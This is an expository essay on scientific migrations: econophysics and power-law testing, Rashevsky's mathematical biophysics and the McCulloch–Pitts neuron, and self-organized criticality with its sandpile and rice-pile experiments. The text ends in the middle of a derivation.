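# Econophysics, complexity science and other scientific migrations that struggled for acceptance

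## How physicists came to study markets and societies

Econophysics is the study of markets and economies by physicists using the methods of statistical physics. The field got its name in the mid-1990s. It is part of a longer history of scientific migrations, in which researchers from one discipline (the migrants) apply their methods to the problems of another (the host field). Mathematicians and physicists moved into biology in the 1930s. Later groups looked for general laws of complexity or studied financial prices, the distribution of wealth and the structure of social networks. Host fields accepted some of this work but ignored or rejected much of it.

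Physics and the social sciences exchanged ideas before any of these episodes, and at first the ideas moved from the social sciences to physics. In the nineteenth century the Belgian astronomer Adolphe Quetelet popularised the statistics of births, marriages and deaths. According to Yakovenko (2007), in *Econophysics, Statistical Mechanics Approach to*, the popularity of these statistics encouraged James Clerk Maxwell when he worked out how speeds vary among the molecules of a gas. Ludwig Boltzmann compared molecules to individuals, and by 1905 he wanted to apply the statistical method to "living beings, society, sociology and so forth". Economists also borrowed from physics, though mostly from Newtonian mechanics and classical thermodynamics. Vilfredo Pareto and Léon Walras both came to economics from engineering.

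Then the disciplines specialised and the connection lapsed. One exception is a 1936 essay in which the Sicilian physicist Ettore Majorana argued that quantum mechanics had given physics and the social sciences the same kind of statistical law. Mantegna (2014), in *Sicily and the development of Econophysics*, reports that Majorana wrote it for a volume in honour of his uncle, a professor of economics. It came out in Italian in 1942, after Majorana's disappearance, and was not translated into English until 2005.

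### What statistical mechanics does

Statistical mechanics derives the bulk behaviour of matter from the interactions of many particles. Nobody can follow every molecule in a litre of air, so physicists assign probabilities to the possible states and work out what is typical.

The central result has a short derivation. Divide a system into two parts that barely affect each other. Their energies add, ε = ε₁ + ε₂, while their probabilities multiply, P(ε) = P(ε₁)P(ε₂). Only an exponential function turns sums into products, so

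P(ε) = c e^(−ε/T),

where T is the temperature and c a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The argument needs randomness and a fixed total of energy. The shape and chemistry of the molecules never enter it.

Phase transitions gave physicists a second reason to leave out details. A phase transition is a change in the bulk state of matter, as when a liquid boils or a heated magnet loses its magnetism. Ordinarily the fluctuations of individual particles average out. At certain transitions, called critical points, they don't, so patches of order appear at every size and the whole system becomes sensitive to small disturbances. Close to such a point, very different systems, such as a fluid and a magnet, obey the same quantitative laws, a phenomenon called universality. *Socio-economic inequalities* (2014), a physicists' review, gives the usual explanation, which is that the collective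 behaviour depends only on a few basic features of the units and on the dimension of the space they occupy. A toy model of a magnet, in which each atom is an arrow that points up or down and tends to line up with its neighbours, therefore yields the right laws near the critical point for real materials in the same "universality class".

Universality has an obvious appeal for anyone who wants to model people. In *Statistical physics of social dynamics*, Castellano, Fortunato and Loreto (2007) explicitly apply it to social modelling by including only the simplest and most important properties of individuals and looking for the qualitative features that result. They also call comparison with data a crucial step.

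Two different arguments for simple models of people are often confused. The physicist Dietrich Stauffer defended such models on the ground that personal quirks cancel in an average over millions, and he noted that Kepler described the planets' orbits correctly while treating the Earth as a point. In *Introduction to Statistical Physics outside Physics*, Stauffer also acknowledged that these methods can reproduce how votes spread across many candidates in Brazil or India but can't predict the winner. His averaging argument works best when people's quirks are largely independent of one another. The second argument, universality, applies when people interact strongly, but only near a critical point. A modeller who invokes it for a market therefore needs some evidence that the market is near such a point and that the toy model belongs to the same universality class.

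The statistician Cosma Shalizi, who took his doctorate in statistical physics, thinks his former colleagues mostly skipped this step. In *Why Oh Why Can't We Have Better Econophysics?* (2007) he blames their training. Statistical physicists had studied phase transitions for half a century, and their students came to believe that details don't matter. Yet no theorem puts plausible models of human choice in the same universality class as the physicists' models, and psychologists had already collected evidence on how people choose. Daniel and Sornette (2008), who are sympathetic insiders, concede part of this in *Econophysics*, where they describe universality in economics as a hope whose value "remains to be validated".

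### Power laws, and how to test for one

Quantities near a critical point typically follow power laws, which is why a power law in economic data looked to physicists like a clue. A quantity follows a power law if, above some minimum x_min, the share of cases larger than x is

Pr(X > x) = C x^(−α).

The positive number α is the tail exponent. The smaller it is, the more common extreme cases are. Suppose a share price moves by more than 4% on one day in 100. If the tail exponent is 3, doubling the threshold makes the event 2³ = 8 times rarer, so the price moves by more than 8% on one day in 800 and by more than 40% on one day in 100,000. If the exponent is 2, moves of those sizes happen on one day in 400 and one day in 10,000. Under a normal (bell) curve with the same rate at 4%, moves above 8% would happen on roughly one day in four million. A distribution has a fat tail if its extremes are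 far more frequent than they would be under a normal curve.

A power law plots as a straight line on two logarithmic axes, because log Pr = −α log x + constant. Since Pareto studied wealth in the 1890s, researchers have looked for straight lines on such plots and estimated α from the slope. In *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007, published in a journal in 2009), Clauset, Shalizi and Newman showed that both steps can mislead. They drew 100 values from each of three distributions, only one of them a power law, and all three plots looked roughly straight. They also fitted a least-squares line to the logarithmic histogram of 10,000 artificial values with a true tail exponent of 1.5, and got 0.39, with a stated error of just 0.05. (These exponents describe the share of cases above x; the paper's own exponent describes the density at x and is larger by one.) A line through the cumulative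 curve gave a much better estimate on those data, but an analyst couldn't have told from the stated errors alone which method was better.

Their remedy starts with maximum likelihood, which means choosing the exponent that makes the observed data most probable. For n values above the minimum the answer is

α = n / Σ ln(xᵢ / x_min),

with a standard error of about α/√n. If the logarithms average 0.5, for example, the tail exponent is 2. To find x_min, they try each candidate value, fit the power law above it, and measure the largest vertical gap between the cumulative curve of the data and that of the fit. The best minimum is the one with the smallest gap.

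This always produces an exponent, even for data that follow no power law, so the analyst then tests the goodness of fit. The test generates many artificial data sets from the fitted law (about 2,500 for two-digit accuracy), refits each one and records its gap. The p-value is the share of artificial sets with a larger gap than the real data. Here a high value means the power law is plausible, and Clauset and colleagues reject it at 0.1 or below. Last, they compare the power law's likelihood with that of rival distributions such as the log-normal, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve.

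They applied these methods to 24 data sets that other researchers had suspected of following power laws, from blackouts to book sales. Seventeen passed the goodness-of-fit test. The seven that failed were the sizes of web downloads, earthquakes, links to web sites, visits to web sites, forest fires, a bacterium's metabolic network and the net worth of the 400 richest Americans. The last result was awkward for the tradition Pareto began, though the rival curves fit the wealth data no better.

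Surviving the test was weak evidence for a power law, though. Only one data set, the frequency of words in *Moby Dick*, earned the rating "good", which required that no rival curve be plausible. For US city populations, war deaths and citations to scientific papers, a log-normal fit about as well. Larger samples also failed more often. The power law failed in four of the five sets with more than 5,000 observations in the fitted tail, but in only three of the other 19. Some of the surviving sets had very few observations, such as 39 religious bodies or 59 blackouts. In the large sets, a strict test can detect departures too small to matter for some purposes. Clauset and colleagues grant that an engineer who plans for overloads may need to know only that the tail is fat. Anyone who infers a mechanism from the curve, as physicists do when they appeal to universality, needs to know its form.

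### From Santa Fe to the first textbook

In 1984 a group of mostly scientists from the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico founded what became the Santa Fe Institute, later the main promoter of complexity science. In *My Part in an Origin Story*, Wolfram recalls a July 1984 letter inviting him to an early workshop held by the group, then called the Rio Grande Institute. The letter referred to fields that deal with "highly complex, interactive systems".

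The Santa Fe Institute's interest in economics owed much to John Reed, the head of Citicorp, whose bank had got into serious trouble over Latin American debt and who distrusted conventional economic advice. According to the physicist Philip Anderson in Physics Today (1992), Reed helped run a one-day trial workshop, and two more workshops followed, led by Anderson and the economist Kenneth Arrow. The September 1987 meeting brought ten physicists and ten economists together for ten days. Bouchaud (2019), in *Econophysics*, says physicists' entry into economics is customarily dated from this meeting. He also quotes Anderson's reaction to the theories then in fashion, that people forecast without systematic error and that prices already contain all available information: "Do you guys really believe that?" A month after the meeting, the US stock market fell by about 22% in a day. In Bouchaud's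 judgement, the exchange between the two groups never continued on a large scale.

A literature did grow inside physics. In 1991 Rosario Mantegna published an analysis of the Milan stock exchange in *Physica A*. *Econophysics* (2009), a review of the field, counts it as the first article on financial data in a physics journal. H. Eugene Stanley coined the name "econophysics" at a conference on statistical physics in Kolkata in 1995, though Daniel and Sornette date it to "circa 1994". *Development of Econophysics* (2021) quotes Stanley's later description of the city as "the nest from which the chicken was born". The name first appeared in print in the conference proceedings, where Stanley and his co-authors suggested that large numbers of humans "might conform to analogs of the scaling laws" that hold for inanimate matter.

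Mantegna describes three workshops that soon followed. The first, in Budapest in July 1997, had 26 hour-long talks and 60 participants. The second, in Rome in March 1998, was smaller and informal, and was called "Statistical Finance". The third, in Palermo in September 1998, had 53 participants and produced the first published proceedings. Stanley opened both the Budapest and Palermo workshops with a talk titled "Can statistical physics contribute to the science of economics?" Some of the Palermo committee disliked the word "econophysics", so that workshop's name included both "econophysics" and "statistical finance". Mantegna and Stanley's textbook, *An Introduction to Econophysics*, came out in 1999.

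### Why they came

Physicists who made the move give both intellectual and practical reasons for it. Daniel and Sornette name three: large new sets of financial data, a shortage of jobs in physics, and the chance to try many-body methods (techniques for large numbers of interacting particles) on the economy. Bouchaud stresses the intellectual appeal of markets, which fluctuate far more than changes in the value of firms seem to justify and where most price jumps occur without news. Physicists were used to systems in which interaction alone produces such upheavals.

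Shalizi gives the least flattering explanation. He says that physics departments trained many more PhDs than they could employ. Physicists who changed fields found it painful to start again from the basics, and easier to decide that the skills they already had were exactly what the new field needed. Finance had meanwhile begun to employ physicists, after the Black-Scholes formula for pricing options brought in mathematics they knew. Some physicists also started firms. *Multifractal analysis of financial markets* (2018) lists the Prediction Company, which Doyne Farmer, Norman Packard and James McGill founded in 1991, and Science & Finance, which Bouchaud and Didier Sornette founded in 1994.

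Shalizi gives more weight to the stock-market bubble, citing a count of physics preprints with the word "market" in their abstracts. The count rose from 25 in 1998 to 108 in 2001, then fell to 79 in 2004, which fits his explanation. But when he extended the series, it reached a new high of 124 in 2006, which fits less well, and nobody corrected for the growth of the preprint server as a whole. He admits that he had made no systematic study. The job-shortage explanation also lacks systematic evidence, since neither he nor Daniel and Sornette give figures for it.

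### Four senses of acceptance

Whether a host field "accepted" the newcomers depends on what the word means, and four meanings need keeping apart:

- Publication: the work appears in journals that the host field edits and referees.
- Citation: researchers in the host field refer to it in their own papers.
- Use: practitioners such as banks, public agencies or city planners rely on its results or methods.
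- Posts: the host field's departments hire the people who do it.

Econophysics has been accepted in some of these ways more than in others. Yakovenko wrote that most of the papers went to physics journals, especially *Physica A*, and that even *Physical Review Letters* sometimes rejected them because "it is not physics". Bouchaud judged the impact on mainstream economics "very little", though he gave no citation counts. Econophysics seems to have done better in practical use. Bouchaud reports that the Bank of England and the OECD had taken an interest in agent-based models, simulations in which many actors follow rules and interact, which interest both physicists and some economists. Wall Street recruited physicists in large numbers, but a bank may hire a physicist for the mathematics and have no interest in theories about universality. On academic posts, *Econophysics Research in India in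 the last two Decades* (2013) describes physicists who work on economics and sociology and "remain in their respective departments".

Stauffer proposed a looser standard for acceptance. When economists at a conference complained that physicists were reinventing the wheel, he counted the complaint as acceptance because it implied that the problem mattered. That seems too generous, since an economist who says "we did this already" agrees that the question matters but rejects the physicists' contribution.

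Stauffer was more convincing about how long acceptance takes. In 1976 the physicist Pierre-Gilles de Gennes and others suggested that chemists' experiments on gels should show the critical exponents of percolation, a model of how random links join into one connected cluster. Chemists took more than a decade to accept the idea widely, even though the chemist Paul Flory had invented percolation theory in 1941 to explain gels. Stauffer thought the wait should be measured in decades for fields as far apart as physics and sociology.

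## Mathematical biophysics, 1930s to 1950s

Nicolas Rashevsky (1899–1972) spent thirty years at the University of Chicago trying to build a mathematical biology modeled on mathematical physics. He had a doctorate in theoretical physics from Kiev, left Russia after the Revolution, and joined Westinghouse's research department in Pittsburgh in 1924. There he studied colloids, liquids with tiny particles or droplets suspended in them. Growing droplets split in two at a certain size, and Rashevsky wondered whether living cells did the same.

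According to the historian Abraham (2004), in *Nicolas Rashevsky's Mathematical Biophysics*, Rashevsky asked a biologist he met at a party how cells divide. The biologist replied that nobody knew, and that nobody could know, because this was biology. The story comes from Rashevsky's student Robert Rosen and may be embellished, but Rashevsky did start reading biology. He came to think that a theorist should begin with abstract cases, even ones that have no counterpart in nature, and add the complications in successive approximations. He thought that anyone who began with real cells in all their detail would fail.

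### The droplet and the nerve

His model of cell division starts with a spherical droplet of liquid A floating in liquid B. A food substance C, dissolved in B, seeps into the droplet and turns into A. Since A doesn't dissolve in B, the droplet grows. Let r be its radius, n₀ the concentration of C outside and n the concentration inside. C enters through the surface and reacts throughout the volume, so

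inflow = 4πr² h(n₀ − n), and conversion = (4/3)πr³ qn,

where h measures how easily C gets in and q how fast it reacts. When the two rates balance,

n = n₀ / (1 + qr/3h).

In a small droplet, the concentration of food inside nearly equals the concentration outside. As the droplet grows, its volume increases faster than its surface area, so the food inside runs short. At r = 3h/q, the concentration inside is half that outside.

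Surface tension holds such a droplet together, because a sphere has the smallest surface area for its volume. Splitting one sphere into two equal ones increases the surface area by about 26%, which requires energy proportional to r², where r is the droplet's radius. Suppose the chemistry inside also produces a force that pushes the contents apart, and that a split releases energy proportional to the volume, and so to r³. Beyond some critical radius, the split releases more energy than it requires, so the droplet becomes unstable and divides.

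Rashevsky took a slightly distorted spherical cell and asked whether the distortion would shrink or grow. The answer depended on the reaction rate, the diffusion coefficients, the cell's permeability and the distribution of forces. The sphere recovers its shape under some conditions, but under the opposite conditions it deforms further and splits, provided it has reached a critical size. The mathematics shows that a growing, chemically active droplet can divide with no special machinery. Only measurements on cells could settle whether they divide this way.

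Rashevsky's model of nerve excitation (1933) came closer to data. A current I changes the concentrations of two factors in the nerve, an excitatory one, e, and an inhibitory one, i:

de/dt = KI − k(e − e₀), and di/dt = MI − m(i − i₀).

At rest e₀ is smaller than i₀, and the nerve fires when e exceeds i. The inhibitory factor responds much more slowly, so during a brief current it hardly moves. Solving the first equation for the moment when e reaches i₀ gives the time t for which the current must last:

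kt = ln[I / (I − I₀)], where I₀ = k(i₀ − e₀)/K.

A current weaker than I₀ never excites the nerve. A current of twice I₀ must last 0.69/k to excite it, and one of ten times I₀ only about 0.11/k. Physiologists had been measuring this trade-off between strength and duration for decades, and Rashevsky compared his values with published ones. He acknowledged that Henry Blair had already proposed the same formula in 1932. In 1939 the neurophysiologist Bernard Katz compared Rashevsky's theory with a later one by A. V. Hill and saw little fundamental difference, except that Hill had tested his predictions extensively.

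### What the biologists objected to

In July 1934 Rashevsky presented his analysis of cell division at the Cold Spring Harbor symposium on Long Island. Evelyn Fox Keller, a theoretical physicist turned historian of science, describes the exchange in Project Syndicate's *Biology's Clash of Civilizations*. Biologists objected that not all cells are spherical, and Rashevsky answered that a theory must deal with the simplest cases first. E. B. Wilson replied in a short paper that mathematics might help in the study of populations but not of individuals. Eric Ponder asked for "more measurement and less theory".

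Wilson also offered the meeting five "axioms", which Lamm, in *Theoreticians as Professional Outsiders*, reads as a warning to uninvited theorists. The first two were that science need not be mathematical and that a subject need not be scientific just because it is mathematical. Wilson did end by praising attempts at "fundamental rational analysis". Keller identifies him as the famous cell biologist Edmund Beecher Wilson, but he may have been Edwin Bidwell Wilson, a mathematician and statistician. If so, one of the sharpest rebukes came from someone who understood the mathematics, and the story of biologists uniting against an outsider needs some correction.

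The symposium was not hostile to physics as such. Its published volume, *Aspects of Growth* (Cold Spring Harbor Symposia on Quantitative Biology, 1934), includes W. T. Astbury on X-ray studies of proteins and the chemist Harold Urey on deuterium. Both brought methods that yielded new measurements.

Biologists did not reject mathematics in general. By 1925 calculus was common in the *Journal of General Physiology*. R. A. Fisher, J. B. S. Haldane and Sewall Wright idealised as freely as Rashevsky did when they worked out how natural selection changes gene frequencies, and their work became part of the foundation of evolutionary theory. Abraham argues that their models fared better than Rashevsky's because naturalists could check the consequences in real populations. The picture of the cell as a droplet was also familiar. The Chicago physiologist Ralph Lillie had used it for years, but he tested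 its implications by exposing sea-urchin eggs to dilute seawater, cyanide and heat.

The Danish biochemist Kaj Linderstrøm-Lang raised a stronger objection to Rashevsky's work than the complaint about spheres. In 1936 the Rockefeller Foundation, which was paying for the work, asked him to assess some of the papers. He noticed that when a derivation could proceed in several ways, Rashevsky increasingly chose the mathematically simplest. The force supposed to act inside the droplet alongside osmotic pressure was also vague, which matters a great deal because the model's critical size depends on the forces inside the cell. At Cold Spring Harbor the same year, Harry Grundfest pointed out that a constant in Rashevsky's formula for the speed of a nerve impulse could vary with the type of stimulus and the experimental set-up.

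Some critics faulted Rashevsky for gaps in his knowledge. W. J. V. Osterhout of the Rockefeller Institute wrote in 1934 that Rashevsky was "so ignorant of biology that he falls into frequent error", but favoured encouraging him provided he worked with a competent biologist. In Copenhagen in 1936, the French biophysicist Pierre Lecomte du Noüy told Rashevsky that his own hypothesis, published ten years earlier, covered the same facts and more. Rashevsky apologised for not mentioning it.

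Rashevsky's defence of the programme probably made matters worse. In 1934 he argued that a mathematical investigation kept its value even if contact with reality came late or never. Two years later he wrote that mathematical biophysics was interesting partly for its "internal logical consistency and beauty". Theoretical physicists of the period also valued simplicity, but they expected a theory to predict something. Abraham thinks that Rashevsky left this requirement out of the method he claimed to be importing. The programme did eventually produce a testable theory. In 1942 Rashevsky's student Herbert Landahl analysed mathematically how a dividing cell lengthens and narrows at the waist, and a year later two researchers measured sea-urchin eggs to check the theory.

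Keller says the two sides disagreed because physicists were content to know that an organism could work as the model described, while experimental biologists wanted to know whether it did. She gives the same explanation for the reception of Alan Turing's 1952 model, in which two imaginary chemicals react and diffuse to produce a pattern in an embryo. But the geneticist Richard Lewontin, writing in The New York Review of Books in 2003, thought Turing's model had turned out to be correct in outline and had still contributed nothing to developmental biology, which worked out the details gene by gene.

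### A journal and a school

By 1938 Rashevsky was running out of places to publish. He had moved from journal to journal as difficulties arose, including a conflict with a referee at *Protoplasma*. John Berrill, the editor of *Growth*, called the papers Rashevsky offered him excellent, but thought the number of subscribers who would appreciate them "probably very small indeed". In January 1939 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, an early supporter at Chicago, agreed to issue a new journal, the *Bulletin of Mathematical Biophysics*, as a supplement to *Psychometrika*, with Rashevsky as editor.

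The *Bulletin* gave Rashevsky a place to publish, but Alvin Weinberg, one of the first students, recalled that his papers there did not get the peer review that established journals required. Weinberg added that the choice was often between the *Bulletin* and nothing. *The mechanism of cell division* (Rashevsky, 1939), in the first volume, is eight pages long and cites three of Rashevsky's own publications from the year before. Warren Weaver, who directed the natural sciences at the Rockefeller Foundation, later complained that Rashevsky wrote many very short papers full of references to his other very short papers.

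Between 1939 and 1945 Rashevsky's papers covered cancer, the locomotion of snakes, the sizes of cities, visual aesthetics and the interaction of social classes, among other subjects. Weinberg thought that with such a wide range he could hardly carry any one model through to a decisive test. Stricter refereeing might have made him concentrate on fewer subjects, although his earlier papers, published in ordinary journals, had the same weakness.

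The training programme did better. By April 1937 Rashevsky had two research assistants and four graduate students. Alston Householder, a mathematician and early member of the group, took courses in histology and neurology and read the biological literature seriously. Weaver opposed any special grant to Rashevsky but was glad to pay for Householder's training, since he wanted more people with skills in both mathematics and biology. Householder later made important contributions to numerical analysis. The group also produced Anatol Rapoport's work on random nets, an early contribution to the mathematics of networks. In 1947 the university made the group an independent unit, the Committee on Mathematical Biology.

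### Money and posts

Unlike many later migrants, Rashevsky held a regular academic post in his host field. Westinghouse laid him off in March 1934, and he came to Chicago the next month on a one-year fellowship from a Rockefeller board. He became an assistant professor the following year and was a full professor by 1946. But physiologists were reluctant to accept him. Anton Carlson, who chaired their department, invited him to join it and then threw him out. In one version of the story, Carlson walked into his office, saw a desk, a chair and a pencil, and asked where the apparatus was. Rashevsky answered that he was a mathematical biologist. Carlson later took him back, but in a separate building.

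The best surviving estimate of scientific opinion comes from a 1950 conversation in which the university's chancellor asked Weaver what the work was worth. Weaver guessed that of 20 well-informed scientists, five would have no use for it. The other 15 would think it interesting and worth supporting, but only about five of them would be confident of success. Weaver had funded the work, so his guess may be too favorable. He still declined to promise substantial new money, and by the end of 1951 he had told Rashevsky to expect no more grants.

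The collapse came soon afterwards. In June 1953 the committee had seven full-time members and one part-time member, and the university then cut it to three full-time members. The National Institutes of Health did not renew two grants. People close to the events gave different reasons:

- The university's administration pointed to its budget, and a new chancellor was indeed cutting staff and salaries to deal with a deficit.
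- Rosen blamed politics. The House Un-American Activities Committee had targeted members of the group, and Rashevsky refused to dismiss them.
- Keller has suggested that the discovery of the structure of DNA in 1953 drew biology in another direction.

The staff cuts are on public record, but their cause remains unsettled, so they are poor evidence of what biologists thought of the models. In April 1956 eight scholars, including the philosopher Rudolf Carnap and the Nobel laureate Albert Szent-Györgyi, protested in *Science*. The committee recovered somewhat, but in 1964 Rashevsky resigned, seven months before he was due to retire, because the dean would not let him or his committee choose his successor.

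In his 2003 review Lewontin wrote that the school had left "no lasting trace". He was not neutral, since as associate dean he had appointed Rashevsky's successor. But the school's journal is still published, as the *Bulletin of Mathematical Biology*, and mathematical biologists founded a learned society in Rashevsky's memory. By 2004 Abraham counted more than 30 centres for the subject in four countries. Lewontin has a stronger case about the school's theories. According to Abraham, even Rashevsky's sympathisers valued the space he had made for mathematical work more than any of his theories.

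### McCulloch and Pitts

In 1943 the *Bulletin* published a paper by the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the young logician Walter Pitts that later became a founding text for artificial neural networks. Its model was at least as boldly idealised as any of Rashevsky's. Each neuron is either on or off at each tick of a clock, and it fires at the next tick if enough of its excitatory inputs and none of its inhibitory inputs are on.

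A neuron with two excitatory inputs and a threshold of two fires only when both inputs are on, so it computes the logical operation "and". With a threshold of one, it computes "or". A neuron that receives a constant excitatory signal and one inhibitory input computes "not". Networks of such neurons can therefore evaluate any statement built from these three operations.

Hoffmann (2018), in *The Dawn of Mathematical Biology*, argues that the *Bulletin* legitimized the group's efforts and that Rashevsky's pioneering work was vital for this paper. The connection was certainly close. Academic Tree's *Nicolas Rashevsky*, an online genealogy of scientists, lists Pitts among his graduate students, though such listings are weak evidence of formal enrolment. Rashevsky's book also influenced people. In a recorded interview, Web of Stories' *The influence of Nicholas Rashevsky's mathematical biophysics*,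 the artificial intelligence pioneer Marvin Minsky recalls finding the book by accident in college and being strongly influenced by it.

One classic paper in the *Bulletin* is weak evidence that a field should tolerate isolated journals, because no one has counted how many of the journal's other papers led nowhere. McCulloch and Pitts also may not have needed the *Bulletin*. In January 1943 *Philosophy of Science*, which had printed Rashevsky nine years earlier, published a comparably speculative paper in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener and two colleagues explained purposeful behaviour by feedback. Still, that was a philosophers' journal, and biologists' journals might well have refused McCulloch and Pitts.

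The paper also had advocates whom Rashevsky's other authors lacked. McCulloch was already an established neurophysiologist, and from 1946 he chaired the Macy conferences, which brought mathematicians together with biologists and social scientists. The mathematician John von Neumann, who attended regularly, became interested in the brain through the paper and used its idealised neurons in a 1948 lecture on automata. Computer scientists adopted them too. The paper therefore influenced mathematicians quickly, and much of its influence was on computer science, which barely existed when it appeared.

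Physiologists still had the same reservation, and McCulloch shared it. In the discussion after von Neumann's lecture, he said that his networks could compute any computable number, but that this did not explain how the nervous system achieved any particular result. Lamm makes a similar point about such models in general, that they are a poor way to find out whether the idealisation fits reality. This defect hardly matters to engineers building a machine, because they can make the components behave as the theory requires.

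## Self-organized criticality

A magnet in a laboratory shows power laws only when someone sets its temperature almost exactly to the critical value. Nobody tunes a mountain range or a stock market this way, so critical points seemed an unlikely explanation for the power laws found there. Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld (1987), three physicists at Brookhaven National Laboratory, argued in *Self-Organized Criticality* that some systems move to a critical point by themselves and stay there. They illustrated the idea with a pile of sand. Unlike Rashevsky's droplet, it could soon be tested on a bench.

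### The sandpile model

The model has four rules:

1. Every square of a grid holds between zero and three grains.
2. One grain lands on a square chosen at random.
3. Any square that reaches four grains topples. It loses four and passes one to each of its four neighbours. At the edge of the grid, grains with no neighbour to go to fall off.
4. Toppling continues until every square is back to three grains or fewer. Only then does the next grain land.

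An avalanche is all the topplings that follow one added grain, and its size is the number of topplings. In the original paper, the numbers on the grid stood for the local slope of the pile, or for the force on one of many coupled pendulums. Most later accounts call them grains, which makes the model easier to picture.

Suppose a grain lands on the centre of this three-by-three grid, which already holds three:

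| Row | Before the grain lands | After the centre topples | At rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 2 3 1 | 2 4 1 | 3 0 3 |
| Middle | 1 3 3 | 2 0 4 | 2 2 0 |
| Bottom | 0 2 2 | 0 3 2 | 0 3 3 |

The centre topples and brings the squares above it and to its right up to four grains each. Both topple in the next step, each losing one grain over the edge and returning one to the centre, which ends with two. The avalanche has a size of three and lasts two steps. The pile held 17 grains before the drop and holds 16 afterwards. No square topples if the next grain lands on the empty square at the middle right, but two topple if it lands on the bottom middle square.

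The pile regulates its own density. Grains arrive one at a time and leave only over the edge. Avalanches on a sparse pile die out before they reach the edge, so the pile fills up, while those on an overfull pile reach the edge and drain it. In a large pile the average settles at 17/8, or 2.125 grains per square, a value that mathematicians confirmed only in 2012. A square can hold three grains without toppling, so not every square in a critical pile is about to topple. That happens only in the one-dimensional version, where each new grain slides all the way down and leaves the pile unchanged.

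Bak and colleagues ran the two-dimensional model on a 50-by-50 grid, averaged over 200 samples. The frequency of avalanches of size s fell roughly as 1/s across two powers of ten. (Avalanche exponents usually describe the frequency of each size, so they are one larger than tail exponents.) Their longer follow-up paper, *Self-organized criticality* (Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld, 1988), tested whether the result survived irregularities. They cut 10% of the links between neighbouring squares at random, and the exponent didn't change. The power laws held even when they cut 25%. They said they couldn't tell whether the exponent was universal or the change was too small for their simulations to detect.

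### 1/f noise and "how nature works"

The subtitle of the 1987 paper was "An Explanation of 1/f Noise". Any fluctuating signal is a sum of slow and fast components, and its power spectrum S(f) gives the strength of the component at frequency f. Pure static has a flat spectrum, and the spectrum of a random walk falls as 1/f². Many real signals lie in between, with a spectrum close to 1/f, so their slow swings are strong and they have a long memory. The 1988 paper listed quasars, sunspots, resistors, hourglasses, the Nile and stock price indices as examples.

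The argument from avalanches to noise goes as follows. Let D(T) be the distribution of avalanche durations, weighted by how many squares topple per step, and suppose that D(T) falls as T^(−a). An avalanche that lasts for a time T contributes mainly at frequencies below about 1/T. Adding up the contributions gives

S(f) ≈ ∫ T · T^(−a) dT, from 0 to 1/f, which is proportional to 1/f^(2−a).

The simulations gave a = 0.43 in two dimensions and 0.92 in three, which implied spectra of 1/f^1.57 and 1/f^1.08. Bak and colleagues called such values "tolerably close to one", though the durations followed a power law over only about a factor of ten.

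Henrik Jensen and his co-authors revised the sandpile's spectrum from 1/f to 1/f² in 1989, according to *25 Years of Self-Organized Criticality* (Watkins, Pruessner and colleagues, 2015). The formula above makes each avalanche's power proportional to its size, but the low-frequency power of a pulse grows with the square of its total. With the correct weight, the largest avalanches dominate and the sandpile has the spectrum of an ordinary random walk. Physicists had also proposed several explanations of 1/f noise before 1987, but Bak and his colleagues thought them too narrow. According to Watkins and colleagues, 1/f noise probably no longer motivates research on self-organized criticality.

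The claims for self-organized criticality had grown by 1989, when Bak and Kan Chen published a paper whose whole abstract read, "Fractals in nature originate from self-organized critical dynamical processes." Fractals are shapes, such as coastlines, that look similar at every magnification. The physicist Leo Kadanoff had asked in 1986 what physics produced them, and Pruessner writes that the sandpile "appeared to be the perfect answer". Bak's 1996 book for general readers, *How Nature Works*, discussed solar flares, which may be relevant to the theory, and word frequencies, which almost certainly are not.

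Watkins and colleagues untangle four claims that readers took from this literature:

- Some systems tune themselves to a phase transition.
- All fractals in nature arise this way.
- All power laws arise this way.
- Criticality explains why history turns on accidents.

Some proponents of self-organized criticality defend only the claim that some systems tune themselves to a critical point. They say it is wrong to claim that the theory explains all fractals or all power laws, and they consider the claim about history much more speculative than the rest. As far as they know, Per Bak never claimed that it explains all power laws, but they think his book encouraged that belief.

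### Sand and rice

The 1988 paper ended by suggesting that readers heap damp sand in the corner of a shoebox at home and watch it slide as it dried, with some slides "very small, others quite large". Seeing both small and large slides is far from enough to establish a power law, however, and experimenters soon made proper measurements.

In *Relaxation at the Angle of Repose*, Jaeger, Liu and Nagel (1989) half-filled a drum 8 cm wide with glass beads about half a millimetre across and turned it by 1.3 degrees a minute. Beads that fell over the edge passed between the plates of a capacitor, which could register just a few at a time. In a second set-up, they dropped much finer beads onto a pile in an open-sided box. They also tried rough aluminium oxide grains. All the versions gave similar results, with no power law. Almost every avalanche swept the whole surface, and they came at nearly regular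 intervals. The spectrum was flat over the frequencies where the theory predicted 1/f.

The reason was that the glass beads came to rest at about 26 degrees after a slide but didn't slide again until the slope was 2.6 degrees steeper, which took about two minutes at 1.3 degrees a minute. For the rougher grains the difference was 5 degrees. Packed grains have to rise slightly to clear the layer beneath them before they can move, an effect Osborne Reynolds described in 1885. The model has no such difference between angles, because a square topples as soon as it passes the limit and can stop just below it.

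Glen Held and colleagues at IBM ran a cleaner test in 1990. They dropped single grains onto a pile on a balance and recorded its weight. Small piles produced avalanches of many sizes, in apparent agreement with the theory, but larger piles had big, roughly periodic slides. In a critical system, the range of avalanche sizes should instead widen as the system grows.

In 1996 Vidar Frette, Kim Christensen and colleagues in Oslo replaced the sand with rice. They fed grains slowly into the narrow space between two upright plates, photographed the pile from the side, and calculated how much energy each avalanche released. The energies followed a power law for long grains, but avalanches of rounder grains had a typical size. Long grains slide and catch on one another, so they lose momentum quickly, while rounder ones keep rolling. The model does not include momentum, so it fit only the long grains.

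The rice piles are therefore the best physical evidence for self-organized criticality and also evidence against its universality. The 1987 paper had argued that the details of the local dynamics would not matter, but the outcome depended on the shape of the rice grains. Christensen and colleagues then built the Oslo model, in which the slope needed for toppling changes at random after each toppling, to represent the different ways grains can lodge. After decades of simulation, researchers still can't establish how avalanche sizes scale in the original sandpile model, but the scaling is clear in the Oslo model and a related one by S. S. Manna, which belong to the same universality class.

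### Other roads to a power law

Outside the laboratory, most of the evidence for self-organized criticality was a straight line on a logarithmic plot. Even when the line passes a proper statistical test, other mechanisms can produce it. Suppose that many quantities start at 1 and grow at a constant rate g, and that each has a constant chance r per year of stopping. The chance that one is still growing after t years is e^(−rt). To exceed x, it must have grown for at least (ln x)/g years. Therefore

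Pr(X > x) = e^(−r(ln x)/g) = x^(−r/g),

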